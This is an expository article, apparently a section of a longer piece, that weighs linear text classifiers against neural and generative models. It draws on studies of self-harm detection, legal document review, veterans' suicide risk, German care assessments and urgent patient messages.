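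Calibrated probabilities can also be used to decide which cases to refer to a person. Suppose a system sends urgent patient messages straight to a nurse and puts the rest in a queue. Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, m the cost of missing an urgent message, and a the cost of interrupting the nurse unnecessarily. If a person can sort a message correctly at a cost of r, referral is worthwhile when r is less than both p × m and (1 − p) × a. If r is $2, m is $1,000 and a is $50, a person should sort every message with a probability between 0.2% and 96%. The software should queue messages below that range and send those above it to the nurse.

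*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies boosted decision trees to TF-IDF features from Australian emergency department notes. The system missed a note describing self-harm and a deep cut to the wrist because its probability, 0.3215, was just below the cut-off of 0.3225. The researchers suggest that people review notes near the cut-off, which would have caught this error but not some others in the paper.

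It would have missed a note that misspelled "polypharmacy" and "agitated", which scored 0.0012, and one that said a patient had taken "aloe" (a lot of) painkillers, which scored 0.0002. A pretrained network might handle such wording better, but the study didn't test one.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. At a second hospital, 150 km away, the probabilities stayed well calibrated, but precision fell from 79% to 71% and recall from 79% to 73%. A model trained only on notes from the second hospital needed six years' worth to match the original, and labelling took up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes. A word-based model can therefore cost more than a network that needs few labels, which would make K negative.

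### The terms that are hard to measure

Even the difference in missed cases takes a large test to measure precisely. Suppose that 300 of the 400 patients appear on both models' lists, 40 only on the network's and 20 only on the linear model's. The network then lists 20 more of the patients than the linear model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35. If the true difference were 5, the linear model would be the better choice at the costs assumed above.

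People will disagree about the cost of a missed patient, since it includes a small chance of a death. The hospital can choose without an exact figure by calculating the cost at which the better choice of model changes, which is $6,000 in the example, and asking whether a missed patient could plausibly cost less than that.

The chance of an unnoticed fault is the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers have documented many faults, such as classifiers that penalize the words "gay" or "you", but these cases don't show how often classifiers in use have one. A linear model's readable weights should lower the chance, though nobody knows by how much.

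Random checks are also slow to find a fault when the category is rare. The network in the example clears about 750 notes a month, of which 5 normally belong to patients it has missed. The fault would raise those 5 to about 13, so a psychiatrist would have to read most of the 750 to notice the increase. Reading only the notes on which the two models disagree is quicker, but it can't reveal a fault that both models share.

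### The dispute over legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are "responsive", or relevant to the other side's request. Most commercial software for this task uses linear models, which it retrains as lawyers label more documents. *Goldilocks* (Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT instead and found that it cut review costs by 10% to 15% on news stories but did worse than logistic regression on the emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida.

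In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two products from the company Relativity on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. One was aiR, which uses a generative model to label documents according to written instructions. The other was an older machine-learning tool that chose documents for a team of 24 contract lawyers to read. An expert who had not seen either set of results labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The sample results below are inferred from the published percentages, and the hours are for the whole review.

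| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Lawyers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and contract lawyers | 47 | 26 | 73 | 1,123 |
| aiR | 64 | 9 | 160 | 18 |

Recall was 88% for aiR and 64% for the older workflow. aiR missed 17 fewer relevant documents but raised 87 more false alarms, so its errors were less harmful overall if missing a document is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Keeling argues in *Results Are In* that this is often true, because a single document can change the strategy of a lawsuit. He led the study and wrote this account for Relativity's blog.

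Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and objected that the two workflows performed different tasks. In the older workflow, a document counted as found only if a contract lawyer agreed that it was responsive, while aiR's choices counted without that check. The machine-learning tool had passed 71 of the expert's 73 documents to the contract lawyers, who rejected 24.

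When the contract lawyers have the final say in both workflows, recall is 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for aiR. Without the lawyers' decisions, recall is 97% for the older tool and 88% for aiR. But the 97% is easy to achieve, because the older tool had passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents on for review. Cormack and Grossman accept that using it this way would probably cost too much.

Their better evidence comes from S-CAL, their own method, which uses logistic regression on word features. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, and it roughly matched aiR on the expert's sample at both cut-offs that aiR's categories allow. Converting the documents to numbers took less than an hour, and S-CAL then took 8 seconds to train and run on an ordinary computer. It gives every document a score and estimates the recall at each cut-off, so lawyers can choose a cut-off that fits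 their costs. aiR offers no comparable way to choose between its two cut-offs.

In the same data, aiR at its strict cut-off agreed best with the expert. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement as the number of documents that both the expert and the system marked as responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them did. aiR scored 0.42 at its strict cut-off, the highest of all, but only 0.28 at its lenient one. S-CAL scored 0.36, and the contract lawyers who had supplied its labels scored 0.32. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so these differences are uncertain.

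S-CAL needs less computing than aiR but probably more of lawyers' time. At the contract lawyers' pace of roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, labelling 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, about three times as long as the work on aiR. Nobody outside Relativity can compare the total costs, because the company declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for heavy use.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman invented continuous active learning, which S-CAL builds on, and Keeling's firm conducted the study he defends. They had clashed before, when Grossman and Cormack (2021) alleged a material error in an article Keeling had co-written, and Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied it in *Humans Against the Machines*. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) measured 89% recall and 85% precision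 for aiR in another document review, so its low precision on the opioid documents may not be typical.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes an unnoticed fault in the older workflow, which used a conventional model. The team's standard quality check, which samples the documents that the software sets aside, estimated recall at 100%, but the random sample of all the documents put it at 64%. The standard check didn't cover responsive documents that the contract lawyers had read and wrongly rejected. Reading the model's weights would not have exposed these mistakes, because people had made them.

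Cameron also doubts the expert's labels. The expert changed 10 labels to responsive after reading aiR's reasons for 151 documents on which his labels and aiR's had differed. He may have been correcting mistakes, or the reasons may merely have persuaded him. Nobody tested whether they could also have persuaded him to change correct labels.

Courts are unlikely to settle which tool a party should use. In June 2026 a federal court in California rejected every objection to LinkedIn's plan to review documents with aiR, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision as meaning that a party doesn't have to provide detailed performance figures unless the other side can point to a specific deficiency. Lawyers therefore have to check recall themselves, using a random sample of all the documents.

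Redgrave's data cover one case, one team and one set of instructions. The opioid lawsuits were also widely reported, so the training data for aiR's language model may have included more about them than about an obscure dispute. On this evidence, S-CAL is a good choice if lawyers will be labelling a few thousand documents anyway, and aiR is attractive if time is short and missing a relevant document is much worse than a false alarm.

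### Suicide risk in veterans' notes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs estimates suicide risk from structured records such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well clinical notes predict suicide, and whether embeddings work better than word counts. The study included 4,584 veterans who died by suicide and about five living veterans for each, matched by facility and existing risk score. It excluded notes from the last few days before each death.

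The table gives AUC for notes from the last 30 days, grouped by the existing risk score. The embeddings column gives the AUC for whichever of three medical encoders did best.

| Existing risk | Word counts | Embeddings | Word counts and records | Embeddings and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Moderate | 0.546 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.698 |
| High | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.748 |

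The researchers also used notes from the last 90 and 270 days. When the models used only notes, the best embeddings had an AUC 0.014 higher than word counts on average across all nine combinations of risk group and period. The standard errors of the individual scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.035, and picking the best of three encoders after the fact biases the comparison in favor of embeddings. Adding the structured records to the word counts raised AUC by about 0.10, seven times as much as switching to embeddings. A hospital with a limited budget would gain more from combining its notes with structured records than from replacing word counts with embeddings.

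All the AUCs are low partly because the veterans were matched to have similar existing scores. Information already contained in those scores could therefore do little to raise a model's AUC.

The study doesn't show that a linear model would do as well. Both the word counts and the embeddings went into boosted decision trees, which combine features in ways that a list of weights can't describe. The encoders were also at a disadvantage because the researchers didn't fine-tune them and removed punctuation and common function words from the notes, losing some of the context that a transformer uses. A current model that receives the full notes might do better.

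Under the cost rule, a gain this small doesn't justify a more difficult audit. The department would do better to start with word counts and test whether logistic regression can replace the trees. None of these models is accurate enough to be the sole basis for deciding who gets help.

### Care-need assessments

Most clinical comparisons favour neural models more clearly. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that language models, a group in which it includes BERT, consistently outperformed traditional methods. The lead isn't always large. *CNSight* (Surana, Law and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for sorting sentences from hospital notes by section, such as medications or family history. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 80.8, compared with 78.0 for a free tool based on handwritten rules and 74.3 for logistic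 regression.

A much larger study covers German long-term care insurance. Assessors rate how independently applicants manage in six areas of life, such as mobility, and these ratings determine a care level from 0 to 5. *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) predicted the results from the assessors' written notes on 72,680 applications, comparing a linear model on TF-IDF phrases of up to three words with a German medical version of BERT. The scores are macro-F1.

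| Task | Linear model | BERT, whole text | BERT, first 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall care level, six levels | 57.6 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
| Average of all seven tasks, full scales | 58.9 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
| Average of all seven tasks, three levels each | 76.1 | 80.8 | not reported |

BERT's lead of 14 points on the overall care level is too large to ignore, although a developer who left BERT at its default length would have chosen the linear model. But macro-F1 doesn't account for how far a predicted level is from the true one, and confusing level 2 with level 5 would change the applicant's benefits much more than confusing it with level 3. An insurer would need the full table of predicted and true levels to apply the cost rule.

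The researchers also compared the phrases that each model relied on most. One of the researchers judged whether the top 20 phrases for each task belonged to the right area of life. With the best method for finding each model's phrases, 87% of BERT's phrases did, compared with 75% of the linear model's. BERT's phrases came from integrated gradients, which estimates each word's influence by tracing how the prediction changes as the input goes from empty to the full text.

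When the researchers deleted words in the order of the list, the predictions got worse by about as much as when they deleted words at random, so the author's approval wasn't evidence that the list was faithful.

Şerbetci and colleagues reject the idea of automating the assessments. They recommend using both models to find circumstances that the official criteria may have overlooked. An error does little harm here, because a person can discard an irrelevant phrase. The faithfulness of the list of phrases would matter far more if an applicant received it as the reason for a refusal.

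### Urgent messages from patients

In some cases, insisting on a linear model would probably harm patients. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) used 280 messages from patients to a health system in Illinois. Physicians helped label each one as urgent or not. One urgent message came from a patient with chest tightness who asked whether to go to the emergency room.

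| Model | Accuracy on urgency (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 76.2 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 71.0 |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 97.5 |

Given only instructions, GPT-4o makes about 138 fewer mistakes per 1,000 messages than logistic regression. If an unnoticed fault would add 300 mistakes per 1,000 to either model, of the same kinds it already makes, GPT-4o would have to be 46 percentage points more likely to have such a fault before logistic regression became the better choice. Running costs wouldn't change this, because classifying a message costs a fraction of a cent. The fault would also be easier to find than one in the suicide search, because staff soon read the queued messages anyway.

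The test was small and came from one health system, but a 14-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious weakness is that the test reports only accuracy, so we don't know what share of GPT-4o's mistakes were missed urgent messages. A health system should measure this before using the model. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports missed cases separately. In one of its test sets, a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion weights found every mention of suicidal ideation.

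BioBERT, pretrained on medical articles, did worse than logistic regression even after fine-tuning. Messages from patients are informal and have little in common with journal abstracts.

### When to choose which model

A linear model is the better choice when the neural network's lead in accuracy is within the test's margin of error. It is also preferable when faults could last for years, as in predictions whose outcomes arrive late or never, unless the network is much more accurate. The case for a linear model is stronger if experts will label thousands of texts anyway, or if people who dispute a decision need a calculation they can check.

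A neural model is the better choice when it avoids many serious errors that a linear model would make on the organization's own texts, with the cut-off set so that staff can handle the number of texts flagged. This is most likely when messages are short or informal and when there are few labelled examples. The case for a neural model is stronger if people see the consequences of errors quickly, because a fault then does less damage before someone corrects it. If a hospital would take a year to discover that a model misses a certain kind of patient, it should require a much larger reduction in errors before choosing the neural model.

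When the costs and the chance of a fault are too uncertain to decide between the models, the hospital can run both for a trial period without letting either clear a patient. Psychiatrists would read every note that either model flags and a random sample of the rest. This takes more of their time, but it measures the difference in errors on current notes and may reveal faults before any patient depends on the result.
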